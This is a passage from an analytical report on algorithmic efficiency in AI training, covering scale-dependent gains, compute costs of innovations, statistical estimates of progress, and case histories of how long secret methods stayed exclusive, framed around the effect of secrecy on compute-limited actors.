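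The size of the overlap is uncertain. When the team used individual training curves instead of fitted trends, the combined gains changed from 1.33 and 7.9 to 2.7 and 5.9. Both are still below the predictions, so an actor who obtains several secrets at once probably gains less than the product of their multipliers.

### A gap that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. They fitted a curve to each family:

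loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

C is training compute, and a larger α means that loss falls faster as compute grows. The modern Transformer had an α of 0.093 and the LSTM had 0.067, so the Transformer's compute advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4 each time its compute rises tenfold. Extending the curves to the compute developers used in 2017 gives an advantage of about 77 times. A Transformer with 2017-style components had an α of 0.089, close to the modern figure, so the changes since then seem to help about equally at every scale.

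The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between parameters and training tokens. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, a result known as the Chinchilla scaling law. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching to the newer rule but did not measure it. Their formula gives a multiplier of about 1.2 for a developer using 10^20 FLOP under the older rule, 3.4 at 10^22 and 18 at 10^24. Nobody knows how many developers followed the older rule.

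At 2023 compute budgets of about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the team estimates that the switch from LSTMs to Transformers improved training efficiency by a factor of 352, the better balance by 3.7 and everything else by about 2.6, for a combined factor of roughly 3,360. The first two gains depend on scale and account for 88 per cent of the total when measured in logarithms, which the team uses because the factors multiply. For someone using only 10^16 FLOP, the same innovations may have improved efficiency by a factor of about 20.

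These totals are extrapolated from much smaller training runs. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and, by the training-compute formula, used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, about 60,000 times less than the 2023 budgets. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent gives totals from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still match the measurements at 10^16 FLOP. If the curves do not have to match there, the range is from 17 to 2.16 million. The LSTMs might also have scaled better with more thorough tuning, which few researchers have attempted.

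The total also counts sparse training as a fixed factor of 2 and leaves out data. Forethought, a research organisation, says in its commentary on the paper, *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, that the fixed factor understates how much gains depend on scale, because the advantage of sparse models grows with compute. Leaving out data may instead overstate that dependence. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that filtering helps less as compute grows and that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

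The growing gap between LSTMs and Transformers is good evidence that scale-dependent gains exist, but it is weak evidence of how valuable today's secrets are. Every excluded actor already has the Transformer, and the gains from newer methods are usually far smaller. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that leading companies often find small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes find medium ones of about 2, and only once in a while find very large ones of about 10.

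### Gains that fade, and gains that appear late

Sanderson and colleagues divide methods into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or do harm until the model is large. They tested several methods in two small models, training each for 50,000 steps. A method's multiplier is the number of steps the unmodified model needed to reach a given loss, divided by the number needed with the method.

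| Method | Their classification | Multiplier, about 50 million parameters | Multiplier, about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention does the same calculation while moving less data, so it reduces training time but not the number of operations. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320. Multi-query attention and sparse attention reduce the work or memory that attention needs, but may lower quality.

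The results support the classification only loosely. The combined gain from the "independent" methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so it was not independent of scale in these tests. Neither of the "dependent" methods produced a gain at either size. The published figures are also inconsistent, because sparse attention reached a lower loss (3.418) than the unmodified model (3.542) at the larger size, which should give a multiplier above 1 by the paper's definition. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the team could not test sparse mixture-of-experts training, one of its main examples of a compute-dependent method.

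*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimisers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The inventors of several of these optimisers had claimed they were twice as fast as AdamW. Much of the claimed advantage came from badly tuned baselines. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast.

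The best alternative optimisers were at most 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon, one of the best, no longer improved the average test score. From its fitted curves, the team predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. For some optimisers, the advantage grew with the amount of data per parameter, so it does not depend on model size alone.

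Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. They derived how the learning rate should change with a model's width and depth, and found that weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, should be inversely proportional to width. With these rules, Muon and two similar optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly disappeared when the rules were wrong.

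This may explain part of the decline that Wen and colleagues saw. They predicted the settings for their largest models from smaller ones and checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW, so Muon's settings could have been further from the best than AdamW's. Small errors matter because, according to Qiu and colleagues, a 2 per cent difference in loss can correspond to a 40 per cent difference in compute.

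So a developer could publish an optimiser but withhold the knowledge needed to use it in large runs. The small group can find good settings by trial and error, but the national laboratory cannot run many trials at 10^25 FLOP. Even so, the delay formula gives a delay of at most about three months for a factor of 1.4. Qiu and colleagues also found their rules using models of modest size and published them, so other teams could probably have found them too.

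### Which secrets a small actor would miss

By the formula from Gundlach and colleagues, the small group would waste about 70 per cent of its 10^22 FLOP without the Chinchilla rule, and the smaller firm or state would waste about 94 per cent of its 10^24 FLOP. Keeping such a rule secret therefore holds back the larger of these two actors much more.

The methods that Sanderson and colleagues combined show the opposite pattern, with a gain of 3.5 in the smaller model and 1.8 in the larger one. Keeping them secret would therefore most affect actors limited to very small models. That could matter for specialised tools that take little compute to train, such as AlphaFold, but much less for a general model that needs 10^26 FLOP, because the gain may have disappeared at that scale.

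The delay formula should therefore use the multiplier for the training run in which the actor would first reach the capability. That run may be much larger than any the actor can carry out today.

### What 36 public methods cost to develop

Outsiders who want to rediscover a method have to run their own experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute such experiments take. He listed 36 innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, including those carried over from earlier versions. For each, he added up the compute used to train every model in the original paper and recorded the combined speed of the chips.

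The table gives some of his estimates and how long eight H100s would take to do the same number of operations at 40 per cent of peak speed.

| Innovation | Year | Operations in the original experiments | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 3.5 hours |
| Rotary encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10^19 | 8 hours |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2 days |
| Chinchilla scaling law | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 | 13 months |
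| DeepSeek's sparse design with many small experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 14 months |
| Balancing experts with biases | 2024 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 10 days |
| Predicting several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | Nearly 4 years |

Of the 36 innovations, 24 took less than 10^22 FLOP to develop, which is the size of the small group's largest run, and all took less than 10^24. Nine took a negligible amount of compute. Most of these nine were ways of splitting training across many chips without changing the result. Developing them therefore required a lot of hardware, but only for short tests, and a group with eight chips would have little use for them.

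Barnett concludes that if governments had limited researchers to eight H100s, or to the compute that trained GPT-2, about half the innovations would still have been possible. The figure for eight H100s is probably too high, because he could not find the hardware used for 13 of the innovations, and ten of those took more than 10^22 FLOP.

He also counts only published experiments. Failed attempts could multiply the compute needed. If every success followed ten failures that each used as much compute, only 17 innovations would fit within 10^22 FLOP instead of 24. He mostly leaves out later tests at larger scale and the earlier research that each paper built on. His list comes entirely from open models, so it excludes innovations that closed developers have kept secret, which may have needed much more compute.

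Other omissions make rediscovery appear to require more compute than it does. Researchers use the compute they have rather than the minimum they need, and those with less would stop unpromising experiments sooner. Someone who knows that a competitor has made a method work can also skip many alternatives.

### Whether lack of compute keeps a method exclusive

Josephson, who worked on the study with Sanderson, argues that the largest advances took a lot of compute to develop and test. If so, export controls would slow the discovery of these methods as well as their use. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI progress, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He points out that progress has not slowed even though there are now fewer frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more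 than most independent researchers have.

The Transformer is a strong example for Davidson's side because it shows that a gain that grows with scale can already be large enough to notice in small runs. It is the largest scale-dependent advance in either study, yet its inventors developed it on a single machine with eight chips. Gundlach and colleagues measured its growing advantage over the LSTM in three days on eight V100s, which Nvidia released in 2017.

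The Chinchilla law fits Josephson's argument better. The old and new rules give nearly the same results at 10^20 FLOP, so a small experiment that only compared the two would have shown little difference. Methods that make small models worse are even harder to find, because researchers with little compute have a reason to discard them.

Forethought adds that scale-dependent methods get easier to find as everyone's compute grows. If nobody had invented the Transformer yet, even a poor version would now beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers would soon notice. A developer could hide such a method from actors who cannot yet run large experiments, but probably not for long from those who can.

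A lack of compute is therefore unlikely to stop the national laboratory from rediscovering methods. The most compute-intensive set of experiments in Barnett's catalogue would take about 4 per cent of the laboratory's monthly compute. Failed attempts would add to this, but finding the right idea is probably harder than finding the compute to test it. Barnett doubts that American export controls will slow this kind of research in rival states.

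The compute needed for research may become a bigger obstacle for smaller actors. Of the eight innovations in the catalogue from 2024, only the method of balancing experts took less than 10^22 FLOP. Among innovations that used a significant number of operations, the number rose by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continued to 2028, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP, the whole compute budget of the smaller firm or state. But the trend may partly reflect how much compute researchers had rather than how much the methods needed.

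## Statistical studies of many released models

Experiments can only test methods that researchers know about. But an unpublished method still makes its developer's models score better than others trained with the same compute. Researchers can therefore learn something about secret methods by collecting the scores, release dates and training compute of many released models and estimating how fast the compute needed for a given score falls. These studies also supply the growth rate in the delay formula, which so far has relied on an estimate that methods improve by a factor of 3 a year.

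### How much compute a year is worth

Suppose that ten times as much training compute raises a model's score by 10 points, and that among models trained with equal compute, those released a year later score 5 points higher. A year of progress then raises scores as much as multiplying compute by the square root of 10, or about 3.2. This estimate depends heavily on how much compute raises scores. If ten times as much compute added only 5 points, a year of progress would be equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute.

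Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the first widely used estimate of this kind for language models. They took 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicted text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an older collection. They started from the Chinchilla scaling law and let better methods make every parameter and every token count for more each year:

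loss = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the number of years since a fixed date. A, B, α and β describe how loss falls as models and datasets grow, and a and b are the yearly rates of improvement. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, compute efficiency grows at a rate of a + b.

The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months. It therefore fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.8 to 6.4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a range of 2 to 6, from a 2024 study.

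Compute and methods improved together over this period, so the regression can't separate them cleanly. It also counts better data as better methods. Extended over nine years, the trend implies a 22,000-fold gain, which Gundlach and colleagues later traced mostly to two scale-dependent changes. But the data don't show a gain of even 10,000-fold. Ho and colleagues warn that they have no compelling evidence that a very small model could match a much larger one by using every modern method. The small group needs a factor of 10,000, so it would be relying on such a match.

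### Comparing models that took different tests

Most tests are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. To follow progress for longer, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 tests on one scale:

score = σ(s × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model scores 50 per cent when C equals D. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through other models that took some of the same tests as each of them.

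The team estimated the effect of compute from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in one family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size and compute. On average, ten times as much compute raised capability by 0.39 units. With compute held constant, the leading models improved by 0.30 units a year, so a year of progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.30/0.39), or about 6.

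Only 12 models determine the 0.39, however. Llama 2 alone gives a yearly factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the team does not know why they differ so much. The range is 1 to 50 after allowing for the uncertainty within each family. The team also estimated the effect of compute from all the models at once, which lowered the yearly factor to 2.7. That figure is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so this approach attributes some of the methods' effect to compute.

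Prices provide a separate check. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a rate of 3.2 a year (90 per cent interval 1.5 to 6.8), derived from the falling price of using open-weight models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. This figure excludes the effect of cheaper hardware, but it reflects the cost of running models more than that of training them.

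### Catch-up progress

The frontier rate is an estimate of how much more compute the leaders would have needed without the year's new methods. Catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached, is probably faster. Followers can train on the outputs of the model they are trying to match, know that the goal is achievable, and may have learned some of the leader's methods. The first model to reach a capability may also have used far more compute than necessary.

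An excluded actor's wait depends on catch-up progress, because a dangerous capability is a fixed target that someone else will probably have reached first.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the best-known estimate of how fast the compute needed to reach a given test score falls. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies catastrophic risks from AI. The paper uses an index that averages ten tests. For each of a series of scores on the index, it lists the models that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model, then fits a line through them to estimate the yearly fall in compute. Across models from 2023 to 2025, the median fall was a factor of 16 a year, and an average that gave more weight to the better-covered scores was a factor of 57.

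The separate lines range from a factor of 2 a year to nearly 30,000. One reason is that the method always selects the model with the least compute, so a single wrong compute estimate can set the whole line. Such errors pushed an early version of the average to about 200. Another reason is that an unusually wasteful first model makes the later fall in compute look steeper. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach one of the scores, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with roughly a tenth of the compute, although methods had not improved tenfold in that week. The choice of score also affects the result. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that in image recognition, an easy target makes better methods look unimportant, because early models could reach it with a little more compute, while a hard target makes better methods look responsible for almost all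 the progress.

A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* suspected that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Without them the average fell to 44, but the median stayed at 16. A comparison of two Alibaba models also supports a high rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train and scored higher, which corresponds to a factor of about 40 a year. The newer model needs more compute to run because it reasons at length before it answers, but the two models' performance was already very close before their final training.

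The critic's other objections are harder to dismiss. Developers increasingly tune models to well-known tests, test questions leak into training data, and reasoning models replace some training compute with compute spent on each answer. The author's overall estimate is 20 a year, lower than the headline figure, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. When the two compared forecasts for one score over the following year, the critic expected a fall of about 13 but cautioned that this would overstate true catch-up progress. The team behind the common scale for tests had tried nearly the same method in an appendix and got a median of 10, with a range from 2 to 400, but considered it less reliable than its main approach.

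In its 2026 review of these studies, Epoch AI estimates that all software improvements, including those made after the main training run, together multiply efficiency by about 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. It is suspicious of this figure because it implies that DeepSeek-V3's methods are about a million times more efficient than those of GPT-2, which appeared almost six years earlier, although the two designs are fairly similar. Better data and scale-dependent gains may explain part of the difference. Distillation, in which a new model learns from an existing "teacher" model, may explain more, because researchers usually leave out the teacher's training compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute.

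### What a faster rate does to the delay

The table applies the delay formula to the national laboratory and a secret method that makes training 3 times as efficient. It assumes that hardware still improves by a factor of 1.4 a year.

| Yearly progress in methods | Wait without the secret | Wait if the secret is public | Maximum delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 months | 10 months | 9 months |
| 6 | 13 months | 7 months | 6 months |
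| 10 | 10 months | 5 months | 5 months |
| 20 | 8 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 60 | 6 months | 3 months | 3 months |

Faster progress lowers the maximum delay, but a shorter period of secrecy is then enough to cause some delay. Keeping the method exclusive for six months causes no delay when progress is a factor of 3 a year, but causes a delay of nearly two months when it is a factor of 20 a year.

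However, these rates depend on secrecy. They already include methods that leaked or that followers rediscovered, so better secrecy across the whole industry would lower them. If it lowered catch-up progress from 10 a year to 5, the national laboratory would wait about 14 months instead of 10. This is the same effect as the steady stream of secrets considered earlier, and it can be larger than the effect of keeping any one method secret.

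The faster compute requirements fall, the weaker barriers built on compute become, even if individual methods stay secret. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites the full range of 3- to 60-fold a year. It points out that governments would have to keep lowering compute thresholds, and that developers could eventually train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. At 10-fold a year, the small group's wait falls from more than six years to about three and a half. That calculation assumes the trend holds over a 10,000-fold reduction, far larger than most of the reductions in the data.

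### Separating shared progress from each developer's advantage

Most of these studies assume that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill, who co-authored a separate estimate of 3 a year, objects that this assumption could make the results much too high or too low. In one case, the true growth rate might be only a ninth of the published one. The assumption also rules out the possibility that some developers have methods others lack, which is what matters for secrecy.

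Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated those differences. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their training compute and their scores on MMLU-Pro, the test of knowledge and reasoning. Their regression equation is

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β0 + β × log10(C) + δ + ν + ε

where y is the score as a fraction, corrected for guessing, and C is training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which has no upper or lower limit, unlike the score itself. δ depends only on the release period and measures shared progress. ν depends only on the developer and measures its advantage over a baseline group of small developers. ε is what remains for each model.

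To turn any of these effects into compute, Mertens and colleagues ask how much extra compute would have raised the log-odds by the same amount:

compute factor = 10^(effect / β)

The estimate of β is 0.789, so ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.789, enough to raise a score from 50 to about 69 per cent. Release in the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) instead of the first (October 2022 to September 2023) adds 0.692, enough to raise a score from 50 to 67 per cent. A developer in the first period would therefore have needed 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5, times as much compute to get the same score.

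The midpoints of those two periods are about 19 months apart, so a factor of 7.5 corresponds to roughly 3.5 a year, close to the first estimate of 3. But the paper's other coefficients make this agreement look partly accidental. The effect for the middle period is 0.702, which means that all the shared progress had come by then. Among the 122 models from major developers, the last period's effect is only 0.307, with a standard error of 0.230. That gives a factor of 2.2, which is statistically indistinguishable from no progress.

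The developer effects convert in the same way. The factors below follow from the published coefficients.

| Developer | Effect on log-odds | Compute factor against small developers | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 61 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 60 | Yes |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 23 | Yes |
| xAI | 0.890 | 13 | No |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 10 | No |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 9 | No |
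| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.667 | 7 | Yes |
| Google | 0.627 | 6 | Yes |
| Meta | 0.535 | 5 | Weakly |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 2.3 | No |

The ranking is surprising if the effects measure valuable secrets. DeepSeek, known for its efficiency, ranks last. OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish little about their methods, rank in the middle, and the data cannot show that they have any advantage over small developers. Treating β as exact gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.2 to about 550 for OpenAI's factor.

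Efficiency also varies widely among models from the same developer. After allowing for compute, release period and developer, the model at the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times as efficiently as the one at the 10th. Some of this gap probably comes from specialisation, since it grows to 186 times on a mathematics test. A developer presumably knows its own methods, so secrecy between companies cannot explain most of the gap within one company.

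### At the frontier and below it

Mertens and colleagues used the regression to explain how the top score rose from 30.2 per cent, by Meta's Llama 2 70B, to 84.6 per cent, by OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute accounted for 77 per cent of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's. The log-odds of the score rose by 2.5 between the two models. Greater compute added 2.9, enough to explain the whole increase, while shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between the two developers added 0.3. GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model, which subtracted 1.3.

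They then looked at the least compute needed for a modest score of 15 per cent, also corrected for guessing. Among major developers, it fell about 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared progress contributed 0.7 to the log-odds and the developers' own advantages 0.8, so the two were about equally important. With smaller developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Over the 26 months from January 2023 to March 2025, these are falls of about 6-fold and 60-fold a year, which happen to match the main estimates from the common scale and from MIRI.

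Mertens and colleagues conclude that secret methods do little to advance the frontier and much more to make smaller models capable. A rival therefore cannot take the lead by stealing methods, because it would still lack the compute. Secrecy matters more against an excluded actor, which needs only an older capability on a smaller budget.

The regression gives each developer the same compute factor at every scale, so it does not imply that a method loses its value at the frontier. Developers' advantages look small there because, on the paper's figures, the compute of the top model grew about 5,000-fold. A factor of 10 is a small part of that increase, but it is the national laboratory's entire shortfall in compute. If OpenAI's estimated tenfold advantage were real, came entirely from its methods and carried over to the laboratory, a complete leak would let the laboratory match a 10^26 FLOP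 model at once. The "frontier" result is therefore only weak evidence that secrecy is unimportant for an actor whose compute cannot grow.

### Compute estimates and the meaning of a developer's advantage

The frontier result relies on GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI has not published. The paper uses an estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, based on figures from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that tracks language models. A commenter on the MIRI post gives about 2 × 10^26, which is 20 times lower. With that figure and the same β, compute would contribute about 1.9 of the 2.5 increase in log-odds and would still be the largest factor, but methods would no longer look negligible. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without any of the website's estimates, and compute remained the main driver.

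The study also excluded ten reasoning models for lack of data on the compute they use to answer questions. When they were included, frontier progress appeared to depend somewhat less on training compute. The data end in March 2025, before most reasoning models appeared, so the study provides little evidence about secrets in reinforcement learning, where leading developers have since concentrated much of their effort.

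The models are not all independent evidence, because many are fine-tuned versions of others. On the main leaderboard, 770 of the entries are built on 211 base models. When a fine-tuned model's own token count was missing, Mertens and colleagues gave it the count of its base model. A small developer that adapts Llama may therefore appear in the data as if it had trained Llama itself, which makes the baseline for the developer effects hard to interpret.

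The larger problem is that Mertens and colleagues define "secret sauce" broadly, as anything that makes a developer consistently more efficient, including good datasets, teacher models and skilled engineering. Tuning models to the test would also make a developer look more efficient. The two largest advantages probably come in large part from copying larger models. Microsoft's small Phi models are a standard example of training on synthetic text. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model it had already trained, then training the result on the larger model's outputs. The 10^21.4 FLOP credited to Minitron is only enough to train a model of its size on about 100 billion tokens, so it leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

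An excluded actor that learned Nvidia's method would still need a larger model to copy from. It also might not need the method, since anyone can download the weights of Minitron and the Phi models. At least part of the 61-fold difference therefore does not come from methods that secrecy could protect.

Finally, the regression estimates one average effect per developer for the whole period from 2022 to 2025. A large advantage that rivals copied within a year could therefore produce the same estimate as a smaller one that they never copied. To find out how long methods stay exclusive, researchers have to follow them individually.

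## Case histories: how long methods stayed with their first users

A developer's exclusive use of a method starts when it first uses the method, but outsiders learn that date late or never. Three later events are easier to date: the first public sign that the method works, the first public description of it, and the first working version by another developer. The first two happen together when a company publishes a method along with its results. If the company releases only a product, rivals know that something works but have to find the method themselves.

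In the table, "by" marks the latest possible date.

| Method | First known use | First public sign that it works | First public description | First independent working version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse language models | Google, by January 2017 | January 2017 | January 2017 | By December 2021 (Meta) |
| Sparse design in GPT-4 (reported, unconfirmed) | OpenAI, by August 2022 | March 2023, with the design hidden | Already public | By December 2023 (Mixtral, a weaker model) |
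| Chinchilla scaling law | DeepMind, by March 2022 | March 2022 | March 2022 | By February 2023 (Meta's LLaMA) |
| AlphaFold 2 | DeepMind, by mid-2020 | November 2020 | July 2021 | By July 2021 (RoseTTAFold, less accurate) |
| Reasoning training | OpenAI, perhaps by November 2023 | September 2024 | January 2025, by DeepSeek | November 2024 (preview of DeepSeek-R1) |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | DeepSeek, by September 2025 | September 2025 | September 2025 | By February 2026 (GLM-5) |
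| Kimi Delta Attention | Moonshot AI, by October 2025 | October 2025 | October 2025 | By August 2026 (GLM-5.3-Flash) |
| Merging specialist models by on-policy distillation | Xiaomi, by December 2025 | December 2025 | By January 2026 | By June 2026 (DeepSeek-V4) |

### Sparse models and the Chinchilla law

Google published the sparse design years before most developers used it. The survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists Google's GShard, from 2020, first among large sparse Transformers. GShard had more than 600 billion parameters and sent each token to two experts. In December 2021 Google reported that another sparse model, GLaM, did better than GPT-3 on most tests and took about a third as much energy to train.

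OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023 without describing its architecture. That summer the newsletter SemiAnalysis reported that GPT-4 was a sparse model with 16 experts, two of them active for each token. OpenAI has never confirmed this. In December 2023 the French company Mistral AI released the parameters of Mixtral, a much smaller sparse model with eight experts per layer, and DeepSeek-V3 followed a year later. By 2026, according to the survey, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 differed in details such as load balancing but shared a basic design.

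If the report about GPT-4 is right, OpenAI's advantage was knowing that sparse training, an already published method, was still worthwhile in a run of GPT-4's size. It kept that knowledge to itself for about ten months after training ended. Most other developers had left the method unused for far longer than that, probably because routing was hard to keep stable and dense models were simpler.

The Chinchilla law is a different kind of secret because it fits in one sentence: train on about 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind published it in March 2022. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, whose largest version had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 21.5 per parameter. Meta needed some of those 11 months to collect the text and train the models. If DeepMind had kept the rule secret, repeating the experiments to rediscover it would have taken a lot of compute,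 since the originals used about 10^23 FLOP. But the rule would have been very easy to leak, and anyone who knew the size of one good model and how many tokens it was trained on could have worked it out.

### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. DeepMind entered it in CASP14, a contest in which teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In November 2020 the organisers announced that it had finished far ahead of the other teams. DeepMind did not publish the full method until 15 July 2021.

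On the same day, a small academic team based at the University of Washington published a rival system called RoseTTAFold. According to Epoch AI, the team had known only the outline of DeepMind's design: AlphaFold 2 used attention to compare related protein sequences, had a component whose output rotates with the molecule, and learned the whole task end to end. The team did not know the exact architecture, the measures of error that training minimised or DeepMind's other training techniques. By Epoch AI's reading of the published charts, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 on the contest's measure of structural similarity and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2, so outsiders reached most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy in seven months without those details.

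The missing ten points of accuracy may have been the hardest to gain. OpenFold, an academic project that retrained AlphaFold 2 from scratch to about the same accuracy, released its trained model in mid-2022, almost a year after DeepMind published the method.

Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP to train, about half of its figure for AlphaFold 2, but the comparison is uncertain. The RoseTTAFold estimate assumes that 64 V100 chips ran for four weeks at 30 per cent of their ordinary 16-bit speed. Those chips also have matrix-multiplication circuits that are about four times as fast, and if the team ran these at 30 per cent of their speed, RoseTTAFold took more compute than AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI's figure for AlphaFold 2, 3 × 10^21 FLOP, is also 30 times the figure Pilz and colleagues gave for AlphaFold. On any of these estimates, the small group's 10^22 FLOP would be enough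 for the final training run.

### Reasoning training

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI showed that accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and more time spent reasoning, but it did not publish the training method and hid the raw reasoning from users. DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online ten weeks later. On 20 January 2025, four months after o1, it released the parameters of DeepSeek-R1 and a paper explaining how it had trained the model.

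The core of R1's recipe is simple:

1. Give the model a mathematics or programming problem whose answer a program can check.
2. Have it write several solutions.
3. Reward the correct ones.
4. Adjust the parameters to make solutions that scored above the group's average more likely.

DeepSeek had published this way of comparing solutions within a group in February 2024, seven months before o1. Because DeepSeek already had a suitable algorithm, it only needed OpenAI's announcement to show that this kind of training produced a large gain when continued for long enough on a strong base model.

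Anthropic may have been faster. Epoch AI heard, but only by word of mouth, that it had reproduced the approach within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic did not release a reasoning model until February 2025. Epoch AI also points out that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so OpenAI would have had the method to itself for longer than the interval between announcements. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI had an internal project, Q*, that could solve school-level mathematics problems. If Q* was an early form of o1's training, OpenAI had the method to itself for about a year before DeepSeek's preview.

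Suppose the national laboratory lacks only this technique and could reach a dangerous capability as soon as it learned the technique. Secrecy then delays the laboratory by two to four months, counting from the announcement, or by about a year, counting from November 2023. An ordinary secret with a multiplier of 3 would cause no delay in the first case and about two months in the second.

### Published methods in 2025 and 2026

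Attention normally compares each token with every earlier one, so the compute it needs grows with the square of the text's length. DeepSeek Sparse Attention adds a small component that scores the earlier tokens using little compute, then applies full attention only to the highest-scoring ones. DeepSeek published the method with a model in September 2025. In February 2026, Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University described their use of it in *GLM-5* (2026).

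The Zhipu team added the method to a model it had already trained with full attention. DeepSeek had used 943.7 billion tokens for this conversion. The Zhipu team used 20 billion, and its converted model still matched the original on most of the team's long-text tests. The team had first tried other efficient kinds of attention on a model with 9 billion parameters, but these made the model less accurate at finding details in long texts. DeepSeek's publication therefore saved the team much of the search for a method that worked, and the team then published a way to adopt it with far fewer tokens.

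Another of DeepSeek's published methods was harder to transfer. GLM-5 combines DeepSeek's compressed form of attention, which needs less memory, with the Muon optimiser. In Zhipu's tests, this combination lowered the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 53.3 to 48.9. Zhipu had to change how Muon treats the separate parts of the attention layer, which raised the score to 51.8. It also changed the number of these parts, because DeepSeek had chosen its number to suit the H800. A follower with a complete description of a method may still need months of its own experiments.

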